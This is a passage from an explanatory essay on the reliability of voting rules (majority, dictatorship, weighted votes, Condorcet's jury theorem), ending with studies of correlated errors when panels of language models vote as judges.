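Majority rule does badly because elections are often nearly tied when each voter is equally likely to choose either option. With 10,000 voters, the winner's lead is typically around 100 votes. About 100 ballots are wrong, and since their effects partly cancel out, they typically shift the lead by about 20. Roughly 16% of such elections have a lead smaller than that, and in many of these the errors shift enough votes toward the loser to reverse the result. A larger electorate doesn't help, because the typical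 lead and the typical shift both grow with the square root of its size.

More accurate counting also reduces a majority's risk less than a dictator's. For small $e$, the majority's risk is roughly $0.64\sqrt{e}$, so reducing the error rate by a factor of 100 reduces its risk by a factor of only ten, compared with 100 for a dictator.

A second layer of voting makes errors more likely to change the outcome. If many large districts each hold a majority vote, and a majority of districts decides, random errors in 1% of ballots change about 6.4% of district results and about 16% of final results. Heilman estimates that errors are more than four times as likely to change the outcome under the American electoral college as under a simple majority vote. The ratio depends on the error rate, and for idealised equal districts it passes four when about one ballot in a thousand is wrong.

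### When most voters lean the same way

Kalai concedes that evenly random votes are "far from realistic". If reviewers have read the same code and it is fine, most will probably approve it. Suppose each of nine reviewers independently approves with probability $p$, and 1% of ballots are still wrong.

| Each reviewer's chance of approving | Majority decision changes | Dictator's decision changes |
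|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4% | 1% |
| 60% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 70% | 1.2% | 1% |
| 80% | 0.4% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 1% |

The two are equally safe when $p$ is about 72%. Above that, the majority is safer because the vote is rarely close enough for an error to change the result. With a dictator, every error in the dictator's ballot changes the decision, however many of the other voters agree. In larger groups, the majority is safer even when voters lean less strongly toward one option. At $p = 60\%$, a majority vote among 101 voters changes its decision about 0.7% of the time, and one among 1,001 voters does so less than once in a billion times.

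The lean may also vary from one decision to the next. If $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, then every number of approvals from 0 to $n-1$ is equally likely among the other $n-1$ voters, and an exact tie has probability $1/n$. One random slip then changes a majority decision as often as it changes a dictator's, which is 11% of the time for nine voters. The 27% and the tiny figures for a strong lean therefore depend on how often the group is divided, and are not general properties of majority rule.

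A few random errors could change the winner of some real contests. *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of the Robustness of (Real-World) Election Winners* (2022) treats the Formula 1 championship as an election. In some seasons, the champion would have had a 22% chance of losing the title after an average of five random swaps between neighbouring drivers in the rankings.

### Majority Is Stablest

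Dictatorship does best in the comparison on evenly random votes because it ignores almost everyone. A fairer comparison includes only rules in which no voter has much influence. Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz (2008), in *Noise stability of functions with low influences*, proved that majority rule is essentially the best of these. Their "Majority Is Stablest" theorem covers balanced rules and evenly random votes with independent errors. For any error rate $e$ below one half and any margin, however small, the probability of a changed result is at least $\arccos(1-2e)/\pi$ minus that margin, provided no voter's influence exceeds a threshold that depends on the error rate and the margin.

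The condition on influence is essential. If 1,001 people let three of them decide by majority, random errors in 1% of votes change only 1.5% of decisions, but each of the three has influence 0.5. Weighted votes can also come close to the majority's stability, as long as no weight is too large. *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) shows that low-influence rules come this close only if they are close to weighted majorities.

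The theorem also doesn't guarantee that majority rule is the best choice for a small panel. Suppose nine reviewers form three groups of three, each group votes by majority, and a majority of the groups decides. Each reviewer's influence is 0.25, slightly less than under a plain majority of nine, and 1% errors change 2.2% of decisions instead of 2.4%. The advantage disappears in larger groups. With 243 voters in five such layers, 1% errors change 6.7% of decisions, more than under a plain majority of any size.

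Noise stability also explains why Arrow's theorem leads to a dictator. When voters rank three options at random, their preferences on A against B and on B against C have a correlation of −1/3. If one balanced rule decides all three pairs, and $s$ is its noise stability at that correlation, the probability of a Condorcet cycle is $(1+3s)/4$. This probability is zero only when $s$ takes its lowest possible value, −1/3, which requires a dictator or a rule that reverses one voter's preferences. Under majority rule with a very large number of voters, the probability is about 8.8%. Mossel and colleagues' theorem implies that no rule that gives every voter low influence can make cycles noticeably less likely than that.

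### How thinly a rule can spread power

Since the influences under a balanced rule add up to at least 1, somebody's must be at least $1/n$. In 1988, Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved that the largest influence must be higher than that, at least a constant times

$$\frac{\log n}{n}.$$

A voter's influence under majority rule, $0.8/\sqrt{n}$, is far above this limit. Michael Ben-Or and Linial had already found a rule, known as *tribes*, that comes close to it. The voters form small groups, and the decision is "yes" if at least one group is unanimously in favour. With 256 tribes of eight, the probability of a "yes" is 63%, and each of the 2,048 voters has an influence of about 0.3%, compared with 1.8% under majority rule.

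But the eight voters in any tribe can force a "yes". The nine reviewers in three groups have a similar weakness, because two reviewers in each of two groups can overrule the other five. Giving each voter little influence therefore doesn't protect a decision from people who act together.

Majority rule has no such weak spots, but if the other voters choose evenly at random, a coalition much smaller than a majority usually gets the result it wants. The lead among 10,000 random voters is typically about 100, the square root of their number, so 100 people who all vote the same way can overcome most leads against them. They win about 84% of the time, and 200 people win about 98% of the time. In a panel of nine, a coalition of three wins 89% of the time.

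*Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions* (2019) notes that "plain democracy" isn't the best defence against coalitions. Miklós Ajtai and Linial showed that some rules resist any coalition of up to about $n/(\log n)^2$ voters, which is far more than $\sqrt{n}$ when $n$ is large. Ivanov (2024), in *Resilient functions*, gives explicit constructions that resist coalitions of the same order. The Kahn–Kalai–Linial theorem limits further improvement, because under any balanced yes-or-no rule some coalition of about $n/\log n$ voters can almost always force the result it wants.

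Giving voters more than two options doesn't remove the problem. Suppose each of $n$ voters names a number from 0 to $n-1$, and the group approves unless someone names 0. One voter can always force a rejection, but no small coalition can reliably force an approval. In *A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions*, Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani (2026) proved that, however many options the ballots offer, at least one of the two results can almost always be forced by some coalition of about $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ voters.

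These results are about coalitions whose members are fixed before the vote. An attacker who can read all the ballots before choosing which to change is more dangerous. Heilman shows that majority rule is the best balanced rule against that attacker after all, because it has the fewest profiles on which changing a given number of ballots can alter the result.

The table compares a dictator with a majority under each kind of fault. Votes are evenly random except in the row on leaning voters, and the attacker and the coalition know who the dictator is. The first four rows show the probability that the result changes, and the last row shows the probability that the coalition gets the result it wants.

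| Fault | Dictator | Majority of nine | Majority of $n$, for large $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker reads all the ballots and reverses one | 100% | 49% | About $1.6/\sqrt{n}$ |
| One ballot, picked at random, is wrong | $1/n$ (11% for nine) | 27% | About $0.8/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Each ballot is wrong with probability 1% | 1% | 2.4% | About 6.4% |
| The same errors, when each voter approves with probability 90% | 1% | 0.05% | Practically 0 |
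| A coalition of $\sqrt{n}$ voters acts together | 100%, if it includes the dictator | 89% | About 84% |

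## When a majority is more accurate than its best member

Reviewers can also make honest mistakes on questions that have a correct answer. Condorcet's *jury theorem* of 1785 gives conditions under which a majority is right more often than any of its members.

### The jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of voters, $n$, choose between two options, exactly one of which is correct. Each voter picks the correct option with the same probability $p$, the voter's *accuracy*. The votes are also independent, so learning that one voter is right doesn't change the odds for the others. The majority is then right with probability

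$$P_n = \sum_{h=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{h} p^h (1-p)^{n-h},$$

where each term is the probability that exactly $h$ voters are right. If $p$ is above one half, $P_n$ rises as voters join and approaches 1. If $p$ is below one half, it falls towards 0.

| Accuracy of each voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.247 | 0.021 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.580 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.753 | 0.979 |
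| 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.988 | Practically 1 |

*Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives a formula for the effect of adding two voters, which helps explain when a majority is more accurate than its best member. The new voters change the result only if the existing group is split by a single vote and both of them join the losing side. They then either correct a wrong decision or reverse a right one, in the ratio $p$ to $1-p$, where $p$ is each voter's chance of being right. If $p$ is 0.6, each new pair corrects three wrong decisions for every two right ones it reverses. If $p$ is 0.4, it corrects two for every three it reverses, so the best group is a single voter.

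When each voter is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip, adding voters improves the majority's accuracy slowly. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, calculated that even with 1,001 voters who are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right only 73.7% of the time.

### Unequal voters

Real reviewers aren't equally good. Suppose one has an accuracy of 0.9 and two have 0.6. Their majority is right with probability

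$$0.9 \times 0.84 + 0.1 \times 0.36 = 0.792,$$

because a correct expert needs at least one colleague to agree, and a mistaken expert needs both to disagree. The group would do better to follow the expert and ignore the others. The two colleagues overrule a correct expert 14.4% of the time and a mistaken one only 3.6% of the time, so they spoil four good decisions for every bad one they prevent.

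The voters' unequal accuracy makes the majority slightly more accurate. If all three had the average accuracy, 0.7, the majority would be right less often, 78.4% of the time. *More, better or different?* (2024) explains that an unequal group can beat an equal one with the same average because its strongest members more than make up for its weakest. The unequal group would still do better by following its 0.9 expert, an option the equal group doesn't have.

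A large enough group can make up for its members' lack of expertise. If independent voters each have an accuracy of 0.6, it takes 41 of them to beat a single expert with an accuracy of 0.9. A majority vote is right 89.8% of the time with 39 voters and 90.3% with 41. Grofman and Owen, with Scott Feld, also proved that if average accuracy stays at a fixed level above one half, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows, however unequal its members are. In small groups, the average can be misleading. Their paper gives the example of three voters with accuracies of 0.72, 0.72 and 0, whose average is 0.48 but whose majority is right 51.8% of the time.

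### The best weights

A group that knows its members' accuracies doesn't have to choose between equal votes and a dictator. Suppose the voters in set $A$ approve a change and those in set $R$ reject it. Either approval is correct, so everyone in $A$ is right and everyone in $R$ is wrong, or rejection is correct and it is the other way round. If both answers were equally likely beforehand and the votes are independent, the odds in favour of approval are

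$$\prod_{i \in A} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \Bigg/ \prod_{i \in R} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The group should approve if this ratio is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and the rule becomes a weighted vote in which each voter has the weight

$$w_i = \log \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

This vote chooses the likelier answer on every profile, so no other rule can be right more often. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). In *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (1984), Shapley and Grofman reported that Lloyd Shapley had proved it separately and that it had already appeared in work on pattern recognition and automata.

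| Accuracy | Weight (natural logarithm) | Unanimous voters at 0.6 needed to overrule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 12 |

An expert who is right 90% of the time is one and a half times as accurate as a voter who is right 60% of the time, but should get more than five times the weight. If five of the 60% voters all disagree with the expert, the expert is still right with probability 54%, but if a sixth joins them, the six are right with probability 56%.

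A voter's weight depends only on that voter's own accuracy. A voter who is right half the time gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) points out that a judge who is right 30% of the time is as informative as one who is right 70% of the time, if the group reverses the first judge's vote.

The same sum can include other information. If nine out of ten changes are harmless, this has the same effect as adding a voter with an accuracy of 0.9 who always approves. If merging a bad change is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one, the group should approve only when the odds that the change is good exceed nine to one. If good and bad changes are equally common and each reviewer has an accuracy of 0.6, approvals would then have to outnumber rejections by at least six.

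### When one expert should decide alone

The best rule is a dictatorship when the expert's weight is at least as large as everyone else's combined. In terms of odds, the condition is

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} \ge \prod_{i \ne 1} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

when every voter has an accuracy above one half. An expert at 0.9 should therefore decide alone in a group with up to five colleagues at 0.6. Nitzan and Paroush's later paper, *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, calls this the "elitist expert rule".

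A small change in one voter's accuracy can change which voting rule is best. In Shapley and Grofman's example, three voters have accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70. The third should be a dictator, because a majority would be right only 67.3% of the time. If the first voter improves to 0.65, simple majority becomes the best rule, with an accuracy of 71.9%. The two rules are equally accurate when the first voter's accuracy is about 0.609, so a group near that point loses very little accuracy if it chooses the wrong rule.

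The same is true of the sixth colleague at 0.6. With six, the best rule is to follow the expert unless all six colleagues disagree with the expert. This rule is right 90.1% of the time, only a tenth of a percentage point better than the expert alone.

Weak voters are more useful when there are two experts. In Shapley and Grofman's example of a group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, one expert alone is right 90.0% of the time, a simple majority 87.7%, and a vote with the best weights 92.7%. Under the best weights, the two experts decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they don't.

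### What the expert's failure would cost

These comparisons assume that the expert is working. Suppose instead that with probability $q$ the expert fails completely and gives the wrong answer to every question. Let $a$ be the expert's accuracy when working, $M$ the accuracy of a simple majority with a working expert, and $B$ its accuracy with a broken one. The expert alone is then right with probability $a(1-q)$ and the majority with probability $M(1-q) + Bq$. They are equal when

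$$q = \frac{a-M}{a-M+B}.$$

For the group with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the majority's accuracy is 0.108 lower than the expert's while the expert works, and 0.36 when the expert is broken. The break-even risk, the probability of a broken expert at which the majority and the expert are equally accurate, is $0.108/0.468$, or about 23%. The table extends this to larger panels with one expert at 0.9 and all other members at 0.6. Its last column covers a milder fault, in which the broken expert answers at random.

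| Panel size | Majority's accuracy with a working expert | Break-even risk, if a broken expert is always wrong | Break-even risk, if a broken expert guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79.2% | 23% | 52% |
| 9 | 80.3% | 14% | 32% |
| 21 | 86.1% | 4.9% | 11% |
| 31 | 89.5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

With 33 or more members, the majority is more accurate even if the expert never fails. In a small panel, though, the expert can be quite unreliable and still be the better choice on average. With nine members and a 5% risk that the expert fails completely, the expert alone is right 85.5% of the time and the majority 79.3%.

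Average accuracy counts all mistakes equally, however, and a group may care much more about some than others. Suppose each of the eight ordinary reviewers has a 95% chance of noticing that a change is dangerous, and the expert's account is approving everything. A majority still rejects the change more than 99.9% of the time, while a dictatorship of the expert always merges it. If one such change would do more damage than many ordinary mistakes, or if an attacker could time the failure, the group might reasonably accept the majority's lower average accuracy.

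With the best weights, the panel of nine follows the expert unless at least seven of the other eight members disagree. This rule is right 90.3% of the time when the expert works properly, slightly more often than the expert alone. When the expert is broken, the rule is right on only 11% of ordinary questions, compared with 59% for the majority, but it still stops the obviously dangerous change 94% of the time.

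If the group knows how often the expert fails, it can also reduce the expert's weight to account for that risk. A 10% chance of a fault that makes the expert always wrong lowers the expert's accuracy from 0.9 to 0.81, and six dissenters out of eight are enough to overrule the expert. This adjustment suits faults that come and go. If the expert stays broken for months, the group would do better to detect the fault and set the weight to zero.

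### Nobody knows the true accuracies

A more basic objection is that the accuracies in these formulas are never known exactly. Shapley and Grofman replied that a group can often use a record of past predictions, and that when there is no such record, the experts can rate each other.

A short test record can make a reviewer look more accurate than they are. Suppose nine reviewers each have an accuracy of 0.6 and answer ten test questions. There is an 81% chance that at least one of them gets eight or more right. A group that made this reviewer its dictator would be right 60% of the time, compared with 73% under majority rule.

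Using an estimated accuracy directly in the formula gives a reviewer with five right answers out of five an infinite weight, which makes that reviewer a dictator. Li avoids this by adding one success and one failure to every record, so that $c$ correct answers out of $n$ give a weight of $\log\frac{c+1}{n-c+1}$. Five out of five then counts as odds of six to one, and a reviewer without a record gets zero weight.

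Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, point out that when voters' accuracies are unknown, no voting rule is best for every possible set of accuracies. They proved that weights estimated from voters' records come close to the ideal ones if the records contain enough of each voter's successes and failures. An expert who rarely errs therefore needs a longer record than a mediocre voter.

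When voters have short records, one option is to use more cautious weights, equal to each voter's estimated accuracy minus one half. These weights can't exceed one half, which stops a lucky streak from giving anyone an enormous weight but also limits the weight of an exceptional expert. Even with perfect estimates, five unanimous voters with accuracy 0.6 could overrule an expert with accuracy 0.999, though it should take 18.

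A group can sometimes estimate its members' accuracies without knowing any correct answers. Grofman and colleagues describe a result by Feld that a voter's rate of agreement with the majority, minus one half, is proportional to the voter's accuracy minus one half. For example, if the majority is right 80% of the time, an independent voter with 90% accuracy agrees with it 74% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy agrees 56% of the time. The agreement rates are 24 and 6 points above 50%, and the accuracies are 40 and 10 points above it, so both pairs have a ratio of 4 to 1.

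The agreement rates themselves would understate the expert's skill. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models the same distortion when fallible judges rate experts. A judge with an accuracy of 0.6 would rate the expert, whose accuracy is 0.9, at only 0.58. The method also requires voters to decide independently, because voters who copy each other agree often and look accurate, while someone who correctly dissents looks inaccurate.

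### Accuracy changes with the task

Even a long track record measures a voter's accuracy only on the kinds of questions it includes. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time about networking code but only 60% of the time about screen layouts, and four colleagues are right 60% of the time about both. Weighting votes by accuracy on networking code would make the expert a dictator even on screen layouts, where the expert is no more accurate than the others.

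| Task | Expert decides | Equal votes |
|---|---|---|
| Networking | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| Screen layouts | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The networking weights are better overall only if at least 42% of the tasks involve networking. Separate weights for each kind of task would be better still, but each estimate would be less certain because it would rely on a smaller sample of the record.

Some questions mislead nearly everyone. In a court case with honest-looking witnesses who are lying, most jurors may be more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) argues for this reason that even huge groups can't be infallible. Suppose each voter has an accuracy of 0.7 on four-fifths of questions and 0.2 on the rest. The average is 0.6, but 101 voters are right about 80% of the time instead of 97.9%, because they get almost all the ordinary questions right and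 almost all the misleading ones wrong. (Their errors are then no longer independent across the whole set of questions.)

*On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that the theorem's conclusion holds either almost surely or almost never, depending on which way the available evidence about the voters' competence leans. Someone who knows little about the voters therefore shouldn't assume that it holds.

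Equal votes are a reasonable precaution when the group has little evidence about its members' accuracy. They require no estimates of it, and no one can become dictator through a lucky test score. They are also the most accurate choice if the voters are equally good. In large groups, they lose little accuracy even when the voters differ. With one expert at 0.9 and 100 voters at 0.6, equal votes are right 98.2% of the time and the best weights 98.8%. In the panel of nine, the gap is ten percentage points, so a small group with a well-tested expert loses much more accuracy by using equal votes.

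### More than two options

When there are more than two options, a group can be reliable even if each voter is wrong more often than right. List and Goodin proved that under plurality voting, the correct option is the most likely winner if voters choose independently and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any other. As the group grows, the probability that the correct option wins approaches 1.

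| Probability of choosing the correct option, then each wrong one | 11 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40; 0.35, 0.25 | 41.0% | 69.2% | 83.4% |
| 0.35; 0.20, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 50.6% | 97.4% | Practically 100% |

The five-option group does much better despite its less accurate voters, because their errors are spread over four wrong answers. A group's accuracy depends on how much more likely its voters are to choose the correct option than its closest rival. If they are most likely to choose a wrong option, adding voters makes that option more likely to win.

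The best weights also change. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive them for language models that choose among $K$ answers. If the models err independently and each wrong answer is equally likely, a model with accuracy $x$ should have the weight

$$\log \frac{(K-1)x}{1-x}.$$

With two possible answers, this formula is the same as the previous one. With four, three models with an accuracy of 0.6 can overrule one with an accuracy of 0.9 if they all agree, whereas it would take six if there were only two possible answers. When there are more wrong answers to choose from, models that err independently are less likely to agree on the same one, so their agreement is stronger evidence that they are right.

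## Shared errors when the voters are models

When two language models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at how 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Helm, Stanford's public ranking of models. Each question had three wrong options, so two mistaken models would agree a third of the time if they chose at random, but they agreed 60% of the time. On a second ranking, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, two mistaken models agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

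Random choice is a low standard, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and mistaken people would probably also agree more often than chance. But a shared wrong answer does the same damage in a vote whatever the reason for it. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both got about 22% of the Helm questions wrong, and on 99.87% of those they chose the same wrong option, so a panel that includes both in effect gives one voter two votes. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

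### Why models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model are the extreme case of shared error. If the model learned a false date for a battle in training, every copy has it. Different models from one developer often start from the same *base model*, the version trained on general text before the developer adapts it to answer questions. Competing developers also use similar methods and train on much of the same public text, so a misconception common on the web can end up in all their models.

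The voters may also make the same errors because they receive the same instructions. If those instructions are ambiguous, most of the models may misread them in the same way. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) lists a shared prompt template as a plausible source of shared error, along with a shared base model and shared training on preferences between answers.

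Kim and colleagues estimated how much some of these factors matter. On the larger ranking, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 7 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about 8 points more often if they had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had neither in common. Part of this may come from faulty answer keys, because when the official answer is wrong, good models that give the right answer are all marked wrong together.

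*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examines ten models that judge other models' answers. Changing the model family, prompt style or random starting point for training, one at a time, didn't remove their shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of automated judge and finds that the two kinds also err on the same cases. It names several possible causes, including overly literal reading and similar training, but its data aren't enough to distinguish between them.

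### Two formulas in place of independence

Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4%. If both are actually wrong on 12%, their errors have a correlation of

$$r = \frac{0.12 - 0.04}{0.2 \times 0.8} = 0.5.$$

This *error correlation* is 0 for independent voters and 1 for voters who always err on the same questions.

It determines how much a group gains from averaging. If one vote has variance $v$, the average of $k$ independent votes has variance $v/k$. If every pair of votes has correlation $r$, the variance is larger by a factor of $1 + (k-1)r$. The average therefore varies as much as that of

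$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

independent votes, which is the group's *effective number of votes*. As $k$ grows, this number approaches $1/r$ but never exceeds it. With $r = 0.4$, nine voters are worth 2.1 independent ones, 101 voters are worth 2.5, and no number of voters is worth more than that.

The other formula gives the error that remains in a very large majority, and it uses a different correlation, $\rho$. In this model, each voter $i$ gets a hidden score for each question,

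$$\sqrt{\rho}\,W + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_i,$$

where $W$ is the same for all voters and $\varepsilon_i$ is the voter's own. Both are random draws from a standard normal distribution. The voter errs if the score is above $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $p$ is the voter's accuracy and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $x$. So $\rho$ is the correlation between two voters' hidden scores, while $r$ is the correlation between their visible errors. Credit analysts use the same model for loans, because many borrowers default together in a bad year.

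In a very large group, the individual parts $\varepsilon_i$ cancel out, and the majority is wrong exactly when $\sqrt{\rho}\,W$ alone exceeds $\Phi^{-1}(p)$. When $p$ is above one half, this happens with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right).$$

For $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.6$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.8)$ is 0.842 and $\sqrt{0.6}$ is 0.775. Their ratio is 1.09, and $\Phi(-1.09)$ is about 14%. One voter is wrong 20% of the time, so adding an unlimited number of voters removes less than a third of the errors. Nine voters get most of that gain, with an error rate of 15%. Nine independent voters would have an error rate of 2%.

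| $\rho$ (hidden scores) | $r$ (visible errors) | Largest effective number, $1/r$ | Error of a very large majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No limit | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 9.5 | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 9.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 13.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 17.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |

The table is for voters with an accuracy of 0.8. At an accuracy of 0.95, a $\rho$ of 0.6 corresponds to an $r$ of only 0.27, so a value for one correlation can't be used as a value for the other.

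The effective number also doesn't determine how accurate a majority is. Suppose voters with an accuracy of 0.8 all copy a single answer on a random 37% of questions and err independently on the rest. Their $r$ is again 0.37, but the majority in a very large group is wrong on 0.37 × 20%, or 7.4%, of questions, about half the error in the table for the same $r$.

### Nine models worth about two votes

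*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these quantities on a real panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and the most common human label counted as correct.

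The average error correlation between two models was 0.391, which gives the panel 2.18 effective votes. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. Kohli also simulated a panel whose members had the same individual error patterns but erred independently, and it was right about 94% of the time. If the models erred independently, all nine would almost never be wrong about the same pair, but this happened 51 times. On the 319 pairs where all nine gave the same label, that label was wrong 9% of the time.

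The best single model was right 71.8% of the time, about the same as the panel, and it did better than the panel on three other sets of questions.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs from another source (SNLI) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
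| Choosing the better of two answers (RewardBench) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

This comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody could have known which model was best without the answer key. Picking the best model on the same questions used to compare them also means luck can inflate its lead, though with 1,000 questions luck is unlikely to explain a lead of 6.5 points.

Weighting the models' votes differently hardly helped. Weighting each model by its accuracy raised the panel's score on the first task from 72.0% to 72.2%. Weights that also took account of the correlations gained 1.4 points on RewardBench but lost 2.5 on AlphaNLI. Logarithmic weights are best for independent voters, but they are not guaranteed to be best when errors are shared. Removing any one of six particular models from the panel raised its accuracy on the first task, by up to 1.3 points.

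Mixing models from different companies didn't help much either. Two models from the same family had a correlation of about 0.44 and two from different families 0.39, but each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93.

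The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had an average correlation of 0.206, which makes them worth 3.5 independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, 21 combinations of models and prompts were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new prompt. The panel outperformed every one of its members. Its effective number was close to that of Kohli's panel, so a low effective number doesn't by itself show that a single model would do better. It also matters how much better the best model is than the rest, and whether the others outvote it when it is right.

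Kohli also reported that a panel of human annotators has an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, roughly twice that of the models. But Kohli simulated these panels by drawing ten labels at random for each pair of sentences from the pool of all annotators' labels. This removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes, and leaves only the effect of some pairs dividing people more than others. The correct answer was also defined as the annotators' most common label. If all hundred people had made the same mistake, it would have counted as the right answer, and any model that avoided it would have been marked wrong. Both features favour the human panel, so the comparison doesn't establish that people's errors are less correlated than models'.

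### Hard questions or shared mistakes?

As Knight and Leveson suggested for programs, voters can also err together simply because some questions are harder than others. Test designers often describe this with the Rasch model, which *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies to models as judges. A voter with ability $\theta$ answers a question of difficulty $b$ correctly with probability

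$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

In this model, voters err independently on any given question, so only the differences in difficulty make their errors correlated.

Differences in question difficulty alone could produce a gap as large as the one Kohli found. Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and nine voters, who err independently on any given question, are each right 95% of the time on easy questions and 45% of the time on hard ones. Their average accuracy is 70%. If they were each 70% accurate on every question, their majority would be right 90% of the time. But the majority of the original nine is right on nearly all the easy questions and only 38% of the hard ones, or 69% overall. The varying difficulty gives their errors a correlation of 0.30, which makes the nine voters equivalent to 2.7 independent voters.

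Kohli tried to allow for this. The 94% prediction comes from a simulation that sorts the sentence pairs into three equal groups by how much the human annotators disagreed, and gives each model a separate error pattern in each group. Difficulty measured this way explained 6.8% of the gap between the prediction and the actual result. With ten groups, it explained 13.5%, and up to about a third on the other sets of questions.

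The increase suggests that a finer measure of difficulty would explain more. Human disagreement is also only a rough guide to what models find hard. Measuring difficulty by the models' own errors, however, risks explaining too much. According to *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026), one model's errors mix the difficulty of a question with the weaknesses of that model. If all nine models share a weakness, this measure would count it as difficulty and hide what Kohli wanted to detect.

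Of the 51 pairs that all nine models got wrong, 36 were in the third that divided people most. For 22 of them, no label had the support of even half the annotators, so it is debatable whether the models were wrong on those. But about half of the wrong answers on the 51 pairs were false reports of a contradiction, though only 16.5% of all pairs were contradictions. This looks like a shared bias. Correlation also remained high on the clearest questions, the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. On these, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes.

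So the figure of 22 points probably overstates how much a more varied panel could gain. The panel's accuracy is 72% either way, but the remedy depends on why the models make the same errors. A different kind of voter could correct a bias the models share, but would also struggle with questions that are hard or ambiguous. For those, the group would do better to gather more information or rewrite the questions.

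### Twenty-eight models and repeated votes

A later study used tasks with clearer answers. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, asked 28 models to approve or reject 1,557 items. The items were factual claims, each with a piece of evidence, solutions to maths problems, short programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Li and Hai planted an arithmetic error in half of the maths solutions and altered 157 of the 357 programs so that each failed a test. Each model voted on every item four times, once with the randomness of its answers switched off and three times with it on, for a total of 174,384 votes.

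Li and Hai estimated $\rho$, the correlation between hidden scores, separately for items that deserved approval and items that deserved rejection. For repeated votes by the same model, the median was 1.00 and the mean 0.84. A model that made a mistake once usually made it every time, so a majority of three votes from the same model was barely better than one vote. For downloadable models from different families, the average was about 0.6, the value in the worked example above, but estimates varied widely. For models with an accuracy of 0.8, the middle 90% of estimates imply that a majority vote among a very large number of models would still make between 21% and 90% as many errors as a single model.

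Real committees also gained little from size. Li and Hai compared committees of 25 with committees of 3 by their *loss*, a score that adds up the two kinds of mistake. The larger committees had a lower loss by about a fifth on the factual claims, 13% on the programs and 11% on the misconceptions. They did slightly worse on the maths problems, as one would expect when many members are close to guessing or lean the wrong way.

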